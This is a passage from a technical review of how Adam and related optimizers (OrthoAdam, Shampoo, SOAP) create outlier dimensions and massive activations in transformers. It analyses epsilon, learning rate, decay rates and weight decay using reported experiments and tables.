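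When He and colleagues trained a standard 130-million-parameter transformer without momentum, the accumulated quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in the fourth moment and was much larger than the cubic and quartic terms. A lower learning rate, a larger epsilon and the SOAP optimizer, which all reduce outliers, also reduced the quadratic term.

However, a large quadratic term does not guarantee high kurtosis. In a transformer that He and colleagues redesigned to work without the usual normalization layers, the quadratic term was also fairly large, but a negative linear term offset it and the second moment in the denominator grew, so kurtosis rose much less.

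A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what else is necessary. Consider one token in a wide stream with kurtosis K and average square m₂, where no coordinate yet dominates the total. If every coordinate changes by the same amount s with a random sign, the relative change in kurtosis is about

(s²/m₂)(6/K − 2).

This is positive when K is below 3 and negative when it is above 3, so random steps of equal size push the kurtosis towards the Gaussian value. If each coordinate instead changes by a fixed fraction c of its current value, again with a random sign, the kurtosis is multiplied by about 1 + 4c² at every step. Random changes therefore produce outliers only if coordinates that are already large change more. The decomposition shows which terms contribute to the growth, but not why some coordinates take larger steps. Feedback between layers is one possible reason.

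With momentum restored at β₁ = 0.9, the linear term dominated instead. He and his colleagues attribute this to momentum mixing different update steps. An example with squares shows how mixing can change the result. If a value rises from 10 to 12 in one step, its square rises by 44, of which 40 is linear and 4 quadratic. If it rises in two steps of 1, the total is the same, but 42 is linear and 2 quadratic. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over roughly ten steps, so it can move growth from the quadratic to the linear term without changing what causes the growth.

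He et al. call the higher-order terms the key driver of rising kurtosis, but because of the reversal, their measurements support this only for training without momentum. Most language models are trained with momentum. Outliers form in both cases, as Kaul et al. showed with RMSProp and Adam, so a full explanation has to cover both.

### How Adam turns vanishing gradients into steady growth

Guo and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why the start token's stream vector grew linearly under Adam. Write the vector as ma + b, where a and b have length 1 and their dot product is ρ > 0. The direction a attracts attention from other tokens, and m is its strength. A later layer normalizes the vector before it computes attention scores, so the score is proportional to

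(m + ρ) / √(m² + 2mρ + 1).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.87 for m = 1, 0.997 for m = 10 and 0.99996 for m = 100. Increasing m always raises the score, so if a higher score lowers the loss, the gradient keeps the same sign. But the benefit becomes tiny, because the derivative falls as 1/m³. The model also needs less additional attention to the start token as training proceeds. Together, these effects limit the gradient with respect to m at training time t to the order of log t / (√t m³).

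Under gradient descent, m grows very slowly. Even at its maximum rate, it would grow roughly like the eighth root of t, apart from a logarithmic factor, so training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 would increase it by only about 40 percent.

Adam divides the shrinking gradient by a second moment that shrinks with it. Since the gradient changes slowly, the ratio stays close to 1, and m grows by nearly the full learning rate at every step. Guo and colleagues confirmed this by simulating a single number with the gradient formula above. The number grew linearly under Adam after a warm-up phase but stayed small under SGD with the same learning rate.

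The simulation explains the growth in length but assumes a fixed direction a. If Adam adjusted each entry of the vector separately and all had consistent gradients, the entries would grow at the same rate. The vector would become long but spread evenly over the coordinates, like the output change after a sign step. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B lie in only two coordinates, so their location needs a separate explanation.

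*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out the same gap in a theory that links large activations to the way normalization damps gradients. The damping depends on the root mean square of the whole token vector, so it cannot single out a coordinate. The theory also sets only a minimum size for the activations, so it does not predict that they will peak and then decline during training.

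A weight matrix can also develop one dominant direction. *S2D* attributes outliers to AdamW's tendency to inflate the largest singular values of weight matrices over long training runs. As evidence, it reports that the largest singular value accounts for 93 and 88 percent of the most extreme MLP activation in layers 5 and 9 of SigLIP2, an extensively trained image encoder, compared with 5 and 18 percent in CLIP, an older encoder. The largest singular values in these layers were 10.8 and 8.2 in SigLIP2, and 3.1 and 4.8 in CLIP.

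These models differ in more than the length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate AdamW's effect. Also, a large singular value makes a layer's output large along one direction, which need not be a coordinate axis. Individual coordinates become outliers only if that direction is concentrated in a few of them.

### A drift shared by all token embeddings

Adam can also create a component that is nearly the same for all tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) studied this in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. A language model scores token i by the dot product of its output embedding eᵢ with the final vector h. The loss gradient for eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The pᵢ and the yᵢ each sum to 1, so the gradients of all embeddings sum to zero.

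Suppose three tokens have predicted probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. SGD moves their embeddings by 0.4ηh, −0.3ηh and −0.1ηh, so the average embedding doesn't change. Adam's first step moves them by η sign(h), −η sign(h) and −η sign(h), so the average shifts by −η sign(h)/3.

Later in training, Adam's steps depend on how often each token occurs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its frequency, so Adam scales up the gradients of rare tokens. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, Adam scales up its gradients about 10 times as much. The updates then no longer cancel across the vocabulary.

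The output layer does not counteract this drift, because adding the same vector to every output embedding changes all scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

To solve this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's second moment in the embedding matrix with the average over all tokens. They compared it with standard Adam in GPT-2-style models, training each configuration three times. For models with 125 million parameters, the table gives the length of the average embedding as a percentage of the typical embedding length.

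| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | Loss with Adam | Loss with Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 67 | 1 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 10 billion | 75 | 2 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| 20 billion | 82 | 3 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

The shared component grew with longer training under Adam and almost disappeared with Coupled Adam. The effect on the loss was smaller and depended on the amount of data. With 760 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens, Coupled Adam had a slightly higher loss than Adam, 2.86 compared with 2.85.

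GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so the drift enters the residual stream at every token. This could help explain why outlier dimensions have similar values across tokens and usually keep the same sign. The idea that token frequency plays a role also fits earlier findings, cited in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), that it drives outlier dimensions during training.

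But a drift in a common direction isn't necessarily concentrated in a few coordinates. Coupled Adam averages the second moment over tokens, not over coordinates, so each coordinate still has its own step size and the updates still depend on the basis in which the parameters are stored. Comparing the kurtosis of the residual stream in the two sets of models would show whether the shared drift contributes to outliers.

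### Which coordinate grows, and when

The forum post *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* follows coordinate 275 of one model during training and traces its unusual behaviour to a small variation at initialization. This fits the idea that feedback amplifies a small early advantage, but a single case can't show how often chance at initialization determines which coordinate grows.

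*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* divides the process into a random beginning, growth driven by weight decay, and competition that leaves fewer coordinates dominant. It presents its results as support for the view that the optimizer, not the architecture, causes the alignment. The role of weight decay is surprising because weight decay shrinks weights. Guo and colleagues also don't include it in their explanation, and their simulated vector grew linearly with a negligible weight decay of 10⁻⁸. Weight decay may therefore affect growth in full models, but a vector may not need it to grow in length.

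The timing also varies. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Extreme ratios were absent at initialization, often peaked early in training and then declined steadily, with different patterns in shallow, middle and deep layers. This can be consistent with the linear growth that Guo and colleagues found in OLMo-7B, because they measured the length of the first token's vector. That length can increase while the ratio falls if the median grows faster than the largest value.

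Repeated training runs with the same starting weights but a different data order could separate the influence of initialization from that of the data. If the same coordinate becomes an outlier every time, initialization largely determines which coordinate grows. If the outlier coordinate changes between runs, early batches must matter too.

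## Learning rate, epsilon and the decay rates

If Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter cause outlier dimensions, making those step sizes more similar should shrink the outliers. Researchers can test this without changing the optimizer by raising epsilon, the small constant in Adam's denominator. When He and colleagues did this, kurtosis fell in every model they tested. But a larger epsilon also shortens Adam's steps, and it slowed learning in their largest model, so the drop in kurtosis may not be due only to more similar step sizes.

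### What epsilon does to a step

If a parameter's gradient has a constant size g, both m̂ and √v̂ settle at g, and Adam's step is g / (g + ε) times the learning rate. The table gives this fraction for two parameters, with gradients of 0.001 and 0.0000001.

| Epsilon | Gradient 0.001 | Gradient 0.0000001 | Ratio of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
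| 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

If one coordinate has a steady gradient of 10⁻³ and another has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, their SGD steps differ by a factor of 10,000. Their Adam steps differ by a factor of only about 1.1 at the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, but by about 5,000 at an epsilon of 10⁻³. For gradients far below epsilon, Adam's step is about (η/ε) m̂, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε. Alignment with the stored axes should therefore fade as epsilon grows, provided that the other premises of the symmetry argument hold.

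The effect of a given epsilon depends on the size of the gradients, which tend to shrink as models grow. If training clips the norm of the full gradient to 1, as is common, the root-mean-square gradient per parameter is at most 1/√N for N parameters. This limit is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ for a model with 130 million parameters and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for one with 7 billion. An epsilon of 10⁻⁵ is well below the first limit but close to the second, so it can have a much stronger effect in the larger model.

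### Kurtosis falls as epsilon rises

He and colleagues varied epsilon in a 130-million-parameter transformer trained on program code, with three runs per value. Kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1 in their measure, fell steadily as epsilon rose from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, but changed little below 10⁻⁶. Judging from the formula, this is likely because few of the relevant gradients are smaller than 10⁻⁶, so reducing epsilon further changes almost nothing.

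Larger values of epsilon also generally reduced kurtosis in their CIFAR-10 image network.

The largest effect appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. With the default epsilon, kurtosis averaged over the layers peaked above 600. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, it peaked below 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

The same change had a much weaker effect in OPT-125m, a small model designed by Meta, which He and colleagues trained on books and Wikipedia. They tried it in the standard model, in one with gated attention, which lets heads reduce their own output, and in one without the usual normalization layers. The table gives kurtosis at the end of training, averaged over layers, and perplexity before and after conversion to 8-bit numbers. Each cell gives the result for an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ first, then 10⁻⁵.

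| Version | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 → 43.6 | 15.40 → 15.19 | 59.0 → 216.2 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 → 16.0 | 14.99 → 14.78 | 17.04 → 15.54 |
| No usual normalization | 12.0 → 6.0 | 14.96 → 14.89 | 15.60 → 15.62 |

Kurtosis fell by 29 to 50 percent in all three versions. The small effect in the standard version is consistent with the estimate above that an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ is a mild change for a model of this size.

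The standard version's 8-bit perplexity of 216 is surprising, because lower kurtosis should make a model easier to store in few bits. The exact figure is uncertain, since the conversion depends on a random sample of text and the standard deviation over three samples was 87.5, but a perplexity of 216 makes the converted model useless. Average kurtosis across layers can fall while one layer keeps values extreme enough to spoil the rounding, so a moderate drop in the average doesn't guarantee a practical benefit.

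### Learning rate and schedule

Lower learning rates also reduce outliers. In the 130-million-parameter models, He and colleagues cut the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, and kurtosis fell across several types and positions of normalization. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0006 in a model with 1.2 billion parameters had the same effect, and neither change slowed learning.

For OPT-125m, they instead raised the peak learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 before testing epsilon. Kurtosis rose from 46.7 to 61.4 in the standard version and from 7.1 to 12.0 in the version without the usual normalization. It stayed at 28.8 with gated attention.

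The learning-rate schedule matters as well as the peak rate. Most of the 130-million-parameter runs used a linear schedule, which raises the rate during the first 5 percent of training and then lowers it steadily. He and colleagues also used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate at its peak until the last 20 percent of steps. If the final fall is linear and ends at zero, the average rate is about 88 percent of the peak, compared with 50 percent for the linear schedule. They report that the longer period at a high rate increased kurtosis with both Adam and Adafactor, a similar optimizer that needs less memory.

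These results fit their analysis of kurtosis growth, in which the quadratic term causes the increase when training uses no momentum. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduces each step's linear term about 3-fold and its quadratic term about 11-fold.

Batch size seems to matter less. He and colleagues trained models on 1 billion tokens with different batch sizes, and therefore different numbers of steps. AdamW produced outliers at every batch size they tried.

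### Weaker scaling, slower learning or smaller steps?

As in the SGD comparisons, slower learning could by itself reduce outliers. This is a serious problem for the 7-billion-parameter result. A fair comparison would train the model with the larger epsilon until it reached the same loss, and then measure its kurtosis.

Slower learning does not explain the results in smaller models. At 130 million parameters, epsilon values below 3 × 10⁻⁴ did not noticeably affect learning speed. The image network learned fastest with epsilon values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, well above the default.

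OPT-125m provides the clearest evidence, because a larger epsilon lowered both perplexity and kurtosis in all three versions. He and colleagues had already removed dropout and then raised the learning rate. In the standard version, each of those changes improved perplexity and increased kurtosis, as one would expect if outliers simply accompanied better training, but raising epsilon did not follow that pattern.

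Orvieto and Gower measured perplexity at different values of epsilon in models with 160 million parameters. Perplexity was 21.6 with an epsilon of 10⁻⁶ and about 21.9 with values from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁵, a difference within the variation between runs. It rose to 23.3 with an epsilon of 10⁻³. They had tuned the other settings for an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, so a higher learning rate might have reduced this increase. They did not measure outliers.

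Some of epsilon's effect on outliers could come from smaller steps rather than from weaker per-parameter scaling. Raising epsilon makes step sizes less equal, but only by shrinking them, most of all for parameters with small gradients. A lower learning rate, which also shrinks steps, reduces outliers too.

The two explanations are compatible. SGD does not favour the stored axes at any learning rate, so large steps alone should not create alignment, but they could strengthen alignment that Adam's separate step sizes create. The epsilon results are good evidence that Adam's scaling contributes to outliers, but they don't show how much of the effect depends on scaling each parameter separately.

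A better test would weaken the separate scaling while keeping the overall step length about the same. Singh's Adam-p family comes close because it gradually replaces each parameter's second moment with the average over all parameters. Researchers could train the same language model with several values of p and measure the kurtosis at each. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### The decay rates

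The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how long past gradients influence Adam's updates, not how strongly Adam scales each parameter's step. Kaul and colleagues compare Adam with β₂ = 0 to SGD with momentum, but at that setting Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the size of its latest gradient, so every parameter still has its own step size. So there is no simple reason to expect outliers to grow or shrink steadily as β₂ changes.

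β₂ does affect how Adam responds to rare gradients. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 1 on every hundredth batch and 0 on the others, and training uses no momentum. With β₂ = 0.95, v mostly forgets the previous gradient before the next one arrives, and the parameter moves by about 4.5 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.999, v stays close to its long-run average of 0.01, and the parameter moves by about 9.8 times the learning rate. In language models, tokens that occur rarely produce gradients like this in the embeddings.

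Outliers form with β₂ set to 0.999 or 0.95, both common values. He et al. used 0.999 for most of their 130-million-parameter models and 0.95 for OPT-125m. These experiments also differ in data, model depth and training length, so they don't show which value produces larger outliers.

Setting β₁ to 0 reduces outliers but does not prevent them. Kaul et al. found this with RMSProp, and He et al. also observed outliers with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.95.

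No published study appears to have varied β₂ systematically while measuring the kurtosis of the residual stream. The closest is a set of 200 training runs by Orvieto and Gower, who combined many values of β₁ and β₂ at different learning rates. They recorded perplexity, which was usually close to its best when β₁ and β₂ were equal. Repeating a few of these runs and measuring kurtosis would provide the missing data.

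### Massive activations respond differently

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) swept β₂ to measure its effect on massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The baseline used a weight decay of 0.1, β₂ = 0.95 and a learning rate that peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to a tenth of that.

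| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Peak learning rate 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| Peak learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.7 | 2,251 |
| Peak learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 | 3,773 |
| Peak learning rate 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 2,723 |
| Learning rate does not fall | 10.7 | 2,870 |
| β₂ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 2,832 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
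| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |

The largest activation grew with the learning rate up to a point and then shrank. It was larger at β₂ = 0.95 than at 0.9 or 0.999. Epsilon, by contrast, has a steady effect on kurtosis.

Timing could explain part of this. Massive activations often grow early in training and later decline, and doubling the number of tokens halved the largest value. A setting could therefore reduce the final value by lowering the peak or by making it come earlier. Distinguishing these two cases would require measurements throughout training.

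In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied attention sinks, which often carry massive activations. In models with about 60 million parameters, lower learning rates made the sinks appear later. The sinks were also weaker, even when the researchers compensated with more training steps, so the lower rates did more than delay them.

### Weight decay limits the size of massive activations

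Removing weight decay from the 7-billion-parameter model more than tripled the largest activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found a similar relationship in a 51-million-parameter model with weight decay (λ) between 0.05 and 0.4. The peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved it. Stronger decay also made the peak occur earlier.

A balance between weight decay and Adam's updates gives this result. Let m be the activation's size, assumed proportional to the size of the weights that write to its coordinate. Weight decay pulls these weights toward zero with strength λm. If Adam pushes them outward with strength c/m, for some constant c, growth stops when c/m = λm, or m = √(c/λ). The researchers inferred the form c/m from the measured peaks, so the peaks are not independent evidence for it.

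The balance describes growth up to the peak but not the later decline. With a weight decay of 0.1, the weights that write to the largest coordinate kept growing while the activation there shrank, and the cause is unknown.

In another test, the researchers continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent at a decreasing one. The largest activation levelled off at the constant rate. This conflicts with the 7-billion-parameter comparison, in which keeping the learning rate constant led to a smaller final value, although the models differ greatly in size and training length.

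Because weight decay changes ordinary activations too, these results are better evidence of its effect on overall size than on alignment. Kurtosis does not change when all activations grow by the same factor, but no published study appears to have measured how it depends on weight decay. Outliers can form without weight decay. He et al. used none in their image network, and Adam still produced outliers.

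Weight decay has opposite effects on attention sinks and massive activations. In Gu and colleagues' models, the share of heads with a sink at the first token rose from 15 percent without weight decay to 41 percent with a decay of 0.5. At a decay of 2.0, the share fell to 6 percent, but the model also predicted text much worse.

The most direct evidence about Adam's scaling comes from Pythia-410m, a public model with saved training checkpoints. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares weight decay with the relative rate at which the loss pushes the weights behind large coordinates to grow. Calculated from the raw gradients, this rate was about 10⁻⁴, far below the model's weight decay of 10⁻². Dividing each gradient by its root-mean-square size, as Adam does, raised the rate for the large coordinates above the weight decay, while the rate for randomly chosen coordinates stayed near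 zero.

At these settings, the large coordinates therefore depend on Adam's second moment to withstand weight decay. SGD might still be able to sustain them, since an SGD run would normally use a different weight decay. The scaled growth rates of coordinates that stayed large overlapped with those of coordinates that later shrank, so these rates do not explain which coordinates stay large.

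## Running Adam's rule in a different basis: OrthoAdam, Shampoo and SOAP

Replacing Adam with SGD removes outlier dimensions but also slows learning, and raising epsilon shortens Adam's steps. A cleaner test keeps Adam's rule, learning rate and number of steps, and changes only the axes in which Adam computes each step. If outliers lie along single coordinates because Adam uses the axes in which the weights are stored, they should disappear when Adam uses different axes. The result depends on the method and on the rest of the model.

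### OrthoAdam

In models trained with Adam, the largest weights belong to the outlier coordinates, for example in the rows of the matrices that write to them. Kaul and colleagues inferred that Adam must give these weights unusually large updates. To prevent this, they designed OrthoAdam, which assigns every parameter matrix its own rotation Q. They draw each Q at random before training and then leave it fixed. A training step has four parts:

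1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it to ḡ = Qg.
3. Update Adam's running averages with ḡ and ḡ², and compute Adam's step s̄ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).
4. Rotate the step back to s = Qᵀs̄ and subtract ηs from the weights.

The rotation is part of the optimizer only, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer and needs no extra computation.

In a large matrix, a random rotation makes the entries of ḡ nearly Gaussian, and Adam's first step keeps only their signs. The resulting step always lies about 37 degrees from the gradient, and its component perpendicular to the gradient points in a random direction. OrthoAdam's first step is therefore a gradient descent step plus noise that favours no stored coordinate. OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, those of Q, but they are unrelated to the stream's coordinates and differ from one matrix to the next.

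The independent-rotations model that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2023 was in effect an earlier version of this test. Suppose a layer reads the stream through a fixed rotation Rᵀ and then a learned matrix W, so its effective weights are WRᵀ. If G is the gradient with respect to the effective weights, the gradient with respect to W is GR. Adam computes a step S from GR, which changes the effective weights by SRᵀ. The fixed rotation rotates the gradient before Adam acts and rotates the step back afterwards, as in OrthoAdam. That model had almost no outliers, while sharing a single rotation across all layers only moved the outliers. By the same reasoning, OrthoAdam with one shared rotation of the stream should produce outliers along the axes of that rotation.

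OrthoAdam does not perfectly isolate the effect of changing Adam's axes, because it may also weaken the separate scaling of parameters. In experiments by Maes and colleagues, random rotations made Adam's second moments more alike.

### One success and three failures

Kaul and colleagues compared the two optimizers in 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, using the same settings they had used for Adam when comparing it with SGD. The table gives per-token kurtosis.

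| Normalization | Attention | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 140 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | softmax-1 | 230 | 381 |
| LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | softmax | – | 323 |

In the first row, changing the axes alone lowered the kurtosis from 140 to the Gaussian value. Perplexity was almost the same, 26.8 compared with 26.6, so neither slower learning nor a worse model can explain the drop in kurtosis. The largest activation fell from 432 to 43.5, which is still about three times the 13.1 from SGD without momentum. OrthoAdam therefore produces larger activations than SGD but does not concentrate them in a few coordinates.

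The first row also limits the role rounding could play. The SGD experiments did not rule out that Adam makes one direction large and rounding then turns it towards a coordinate. With OrthoAdam, the computer still stores and rounds the weights and activations in the same axes, yet the alignment disappeared. Rounding could therefore play a part only if the rotation also prevents the large direction from forming.

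The other rows show that this success also depends on the normalization and the softmax. Outliers returned with LayerNorm or with one gain per coordinate, and in the second case they were stronger than with Adam. They also returned with ordinary softmax. All seven runs had perplexities between 26.5 and 27.3.

### First and later tokens

Longer runs by Kaul and colleagues show where the outliers return. All the models had a single gain in each normalization. Each cell gives the kurtosis at the first token, then the average kurtosis over later tokens.

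| Model | Adam, softmax | Adam, softmax-1 | OrthoAdam, softmax | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 314 / 78 | 106 / 81 | 261 / 11 | 7.6 / 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 515 / 142 | 175 / 144 | 446 / 20 | 10.1 / 7.3 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 820 / 162 | – | – | 3.1 / 3.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 1,657 / 352 | – | – | 3.1 / 3.0 |
| Llama2, 130M | 435 / 170 | 208 / 181 | 436 / 170 | 4.2 / 6.9 |

In the two smaller GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis at later tokens by about 86 percent but barely changed it at the first token. The value of 323 for OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax in the shorter runs therefore probably comes mainly from the first token. Softmax-1 alone lowered the kurtosis at the first token by half or more and left it roughly unchanged at later tokens.

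Kaul and colleagues conclude from results like these that attention to the first token and outliers across all tokens are unrelated and need separate solutions, but the Llama2 results contradict this. Neither softmax-1 nor OrthoAdam alone reduced the Llama2 model's kurtosis at later tokens, but together they lowered it from 170 to 6.9. If the two problems were unrelated, OrthoAdam should have fixed the later tokens without softmax-1. How often heads attend to the first token does not explain why the Llama2 model needed both changes. With Adam and ordinary softmax, the first token received the most attention in about 10 percent of cases in that model, compared with 53 percent in GPT-2 of the same size.

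The paper's headline result is that the two changes together reduced first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At that size, storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578 without the two changes, and from 13.3 to 13.6 with them. The paper includes no runs with OrthoAdam alone at 350 million parameters or above.

### Why softmax should not have mattered

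The need for softmax-1 is hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. With a single gain and GPT-2's usual Gaussian initialization, the argument's premises about the loss and the initial weights hold whichever attention function the model uses. A particular Q singles out certain axes, but if every rotation is equally likely, no stored coordinate is favored on average. A massive activation could still form at the first token, but it should point in a random direction, and its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

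The 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model instead had a kurtosis of 446 at that token. A vector with 768 coordinates has roughly that kurtosis if one coordinate holds three quarters of its squared length. Something in training must still have distinguished the stored axes.

One possible cause is the rotation itself. The algorithm treats each parameter as one long vector, but fully rotating a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights would require a rotation matrix with 5.6 trillion entries. A practical version has to rotate smaller groups of weights or only one side of the matrix, which could leave Adam's preference for the stream's coordinates intact in some places. Rounding and dropout are other possible causes. Softmax-1 might then help by removing the large activity that a weak remaining preference would otherwise align with those coordinates. Rerunning the failed cases with a rotation that provably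 mixes all the stream's coordinates in every matrix would test whether incomplete rotation is the cause.

### Shampoo and SOAP

OrthoAdam picks its axes at random. Shampoo and SOAP derive them from the gradients. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, start from the idea that a preconditioner should take account of correlations between the gradients of different weights. Storing all these correlations would again take trillions of numbers, so Shampoo keeps one matrix for the rows of the gradient G and one for its columns:

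- L ← L + GGᵀ
- R ← R + GᵀG
- W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

For a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix, L and R together have about 10 million entries.

Suppose a weight matrix has two rows and the average of GGᵀ is

(5, 4)
(4, 5).

Both rows have a mean squared gradient of 5, so a method that treats each row separately scales them equally. But the off-diagonal 4 means that their gradients are positively correlated. The mean square is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). These two perpendicular directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. The gradient's components along them are uncorrelated. Shampoo scales the gradient down more along (1, 1) than along (1, −1).

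Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, proved that a version of Shampoo is the same as running Adafactor in these axes. Adafactor stores only the row and column totals of the squared gradients. The proof uses exponents of −1/2 in place of −1/4, averages over the whole dataset, and a scalar correction to the step. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the average GGᵀ, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let vⱼ be those of the average GᵀG, with eigenvalues μⱼ. In the new axes, the gradient has entries G′ᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀGvⱼ. Because the vⱼ form a complete set of axes, the average total for row i is

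E Σⱼ (uᵢᵀGvⱼ)² = E ‖uᵢᵀG‖² = uᵢᵀ E[GGᵀ] uᵢ = λᵢ.

In the same way, the total for column j is μⱼ. Both methods therefore divide G′ᵢⱼ by √(λᵢμⱼ / Σλ).

This result suggested an obvious variation, which is to run Adam in the same axes. That is SOAP. Let Q_L and Q_R be the matrices whose columns are the current eigenvectors. A step then proceeds as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient to G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R, and rotate the momentum M in the same way to M′.
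2. Update a separate second moment V for every entry of G′.
3. Compute N′ = M′ / (√V + ε), rotate it back to N = Q_L N′ Q_Rᵀ, and subtract ηN from the weights.
4. Update L and R, here as running averages, and recompute the eigenvectors every few steps.

If both rotations are the identity, SOAP is Adam. SOAP updates the second moments at every step but the axes only occasionally. In large-batch training of language models with 360 and 660 million parameters, Vyas and colleagues needed over 40 percent fewer steps with SOAP than with AdamW. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations of a single matrix that would remove all correlations from the gradient and equalize its scale.

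Rotating the residual stream also rotates the eigenvectors that SOAP and Shampoo use, so G′ is unchanged and the step rotates with the stream. Both methods are therefore equivariant to rotation. OrthoAdam's Q stays fixed, so a rotated model would in general follow a different training path.

They also avoid the confound that affects OrthoAdam. A random rotation tends to even out the second moments, whereas using the eigenvectors as axes makes them more uneven. In the example above, the row totals are 5 and 5 in the stored axes and 9 and 1 in the eigenvector axes, and no other choice of axes makes them more uneven. If outliers disappear with SOAP, weaker scaling is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

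### Outliers under SOAP

He et al. compared four optimizers in a 130-million-parameter transformer with ordinary softmax and no gains: AdamW and Adafactor in the stored axes, and SOAP and Adafactor in Shampoo's axes. Both rotated versions greatly reduced the kurtosis, so the choice of axes mattered much more than the choice of scaling rule. The rotated versions also learned faster per step, so slower learning can't explain the lower kurtosis here. AdamW and SOAP differed in the same way at every batch size tested.

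Another measurement from these runs suggests what happened to the large activity. He and colleagues scaled the activations to an average square of 1 and derived an identity for n tokens and d coordinates:

n²d × kurtosis + C = S.

S is the sum of squared dot products between all pairs of token vectors, including each token with itself, and C measures correlations between different coordinates. Suppose every token has the vector (2, 0, 0, 0). By the paper's measure, the kurtosis is 4, and C is zero. Rotating this vector to (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the dot products unchanged, so S stays the same, but the kurtosis falls to 1 and C accounts for the rest of S.

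The trained models showed the same pattern. Token vectors were more similar to one another with the rotated optimizers than with AdamW and Adafactor, but nearly all of this similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates. The models still had strong directions common to many tokens, though these did not lie along single coordinates. This is the clearest evidence so far that the optimizer's axes affect alignment with the coordinates separately from the overall structure of the activations.

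He et al. also trained three versions of OPT-125m with SOAP. The AdamW column uses the same peak learning rate and epsilon. The lowest possible kurtosis is again 1.

| Version | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, SOAP | 8-bit perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| No usual normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

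The standard version has LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, two conditions under which OrthoAdam failed, but SOAP lowered its kurtosis by 92 percent. Raising AdamW's epsilon had lowered it only to 43.6. The standard version also remained usable in 8 bits only with SOAP. With AdamW, its 8-bit perplexity was never below 59.

With gated attention, kurtosis under SOAP was no lower than the 16.0 reached with a larger epsilon. Gated attention lowers kurtosis under AdamW, so it is odd that under SOAP the gated version had three times the kurtosis of the standard one. A stream with no preferred axes would typically have a kurtosis between 1 and 3, so both versions still had some alignment with the stored coordinates.

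One possible explanation is that SOAP doesn't rotate every parameter. Vyas and colleagues apply plain AdamW to one-dimensional parameters, such as normalization gains and the biases that layers add to the stream. In OPT, these vectors have one entry per stream coordinate, so part of the training still uses the stored axes. The gains would also break the rotational symmetry under any optimizer. SOAP leaves the vocabulary side of the embedding matrix unrotated to save memory, but this shouldn't privilege the stream's stored axes, since that side's axes are tokens. None of this explains why gated attention in particular should be worse.

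### A conflicting result for Shampoo
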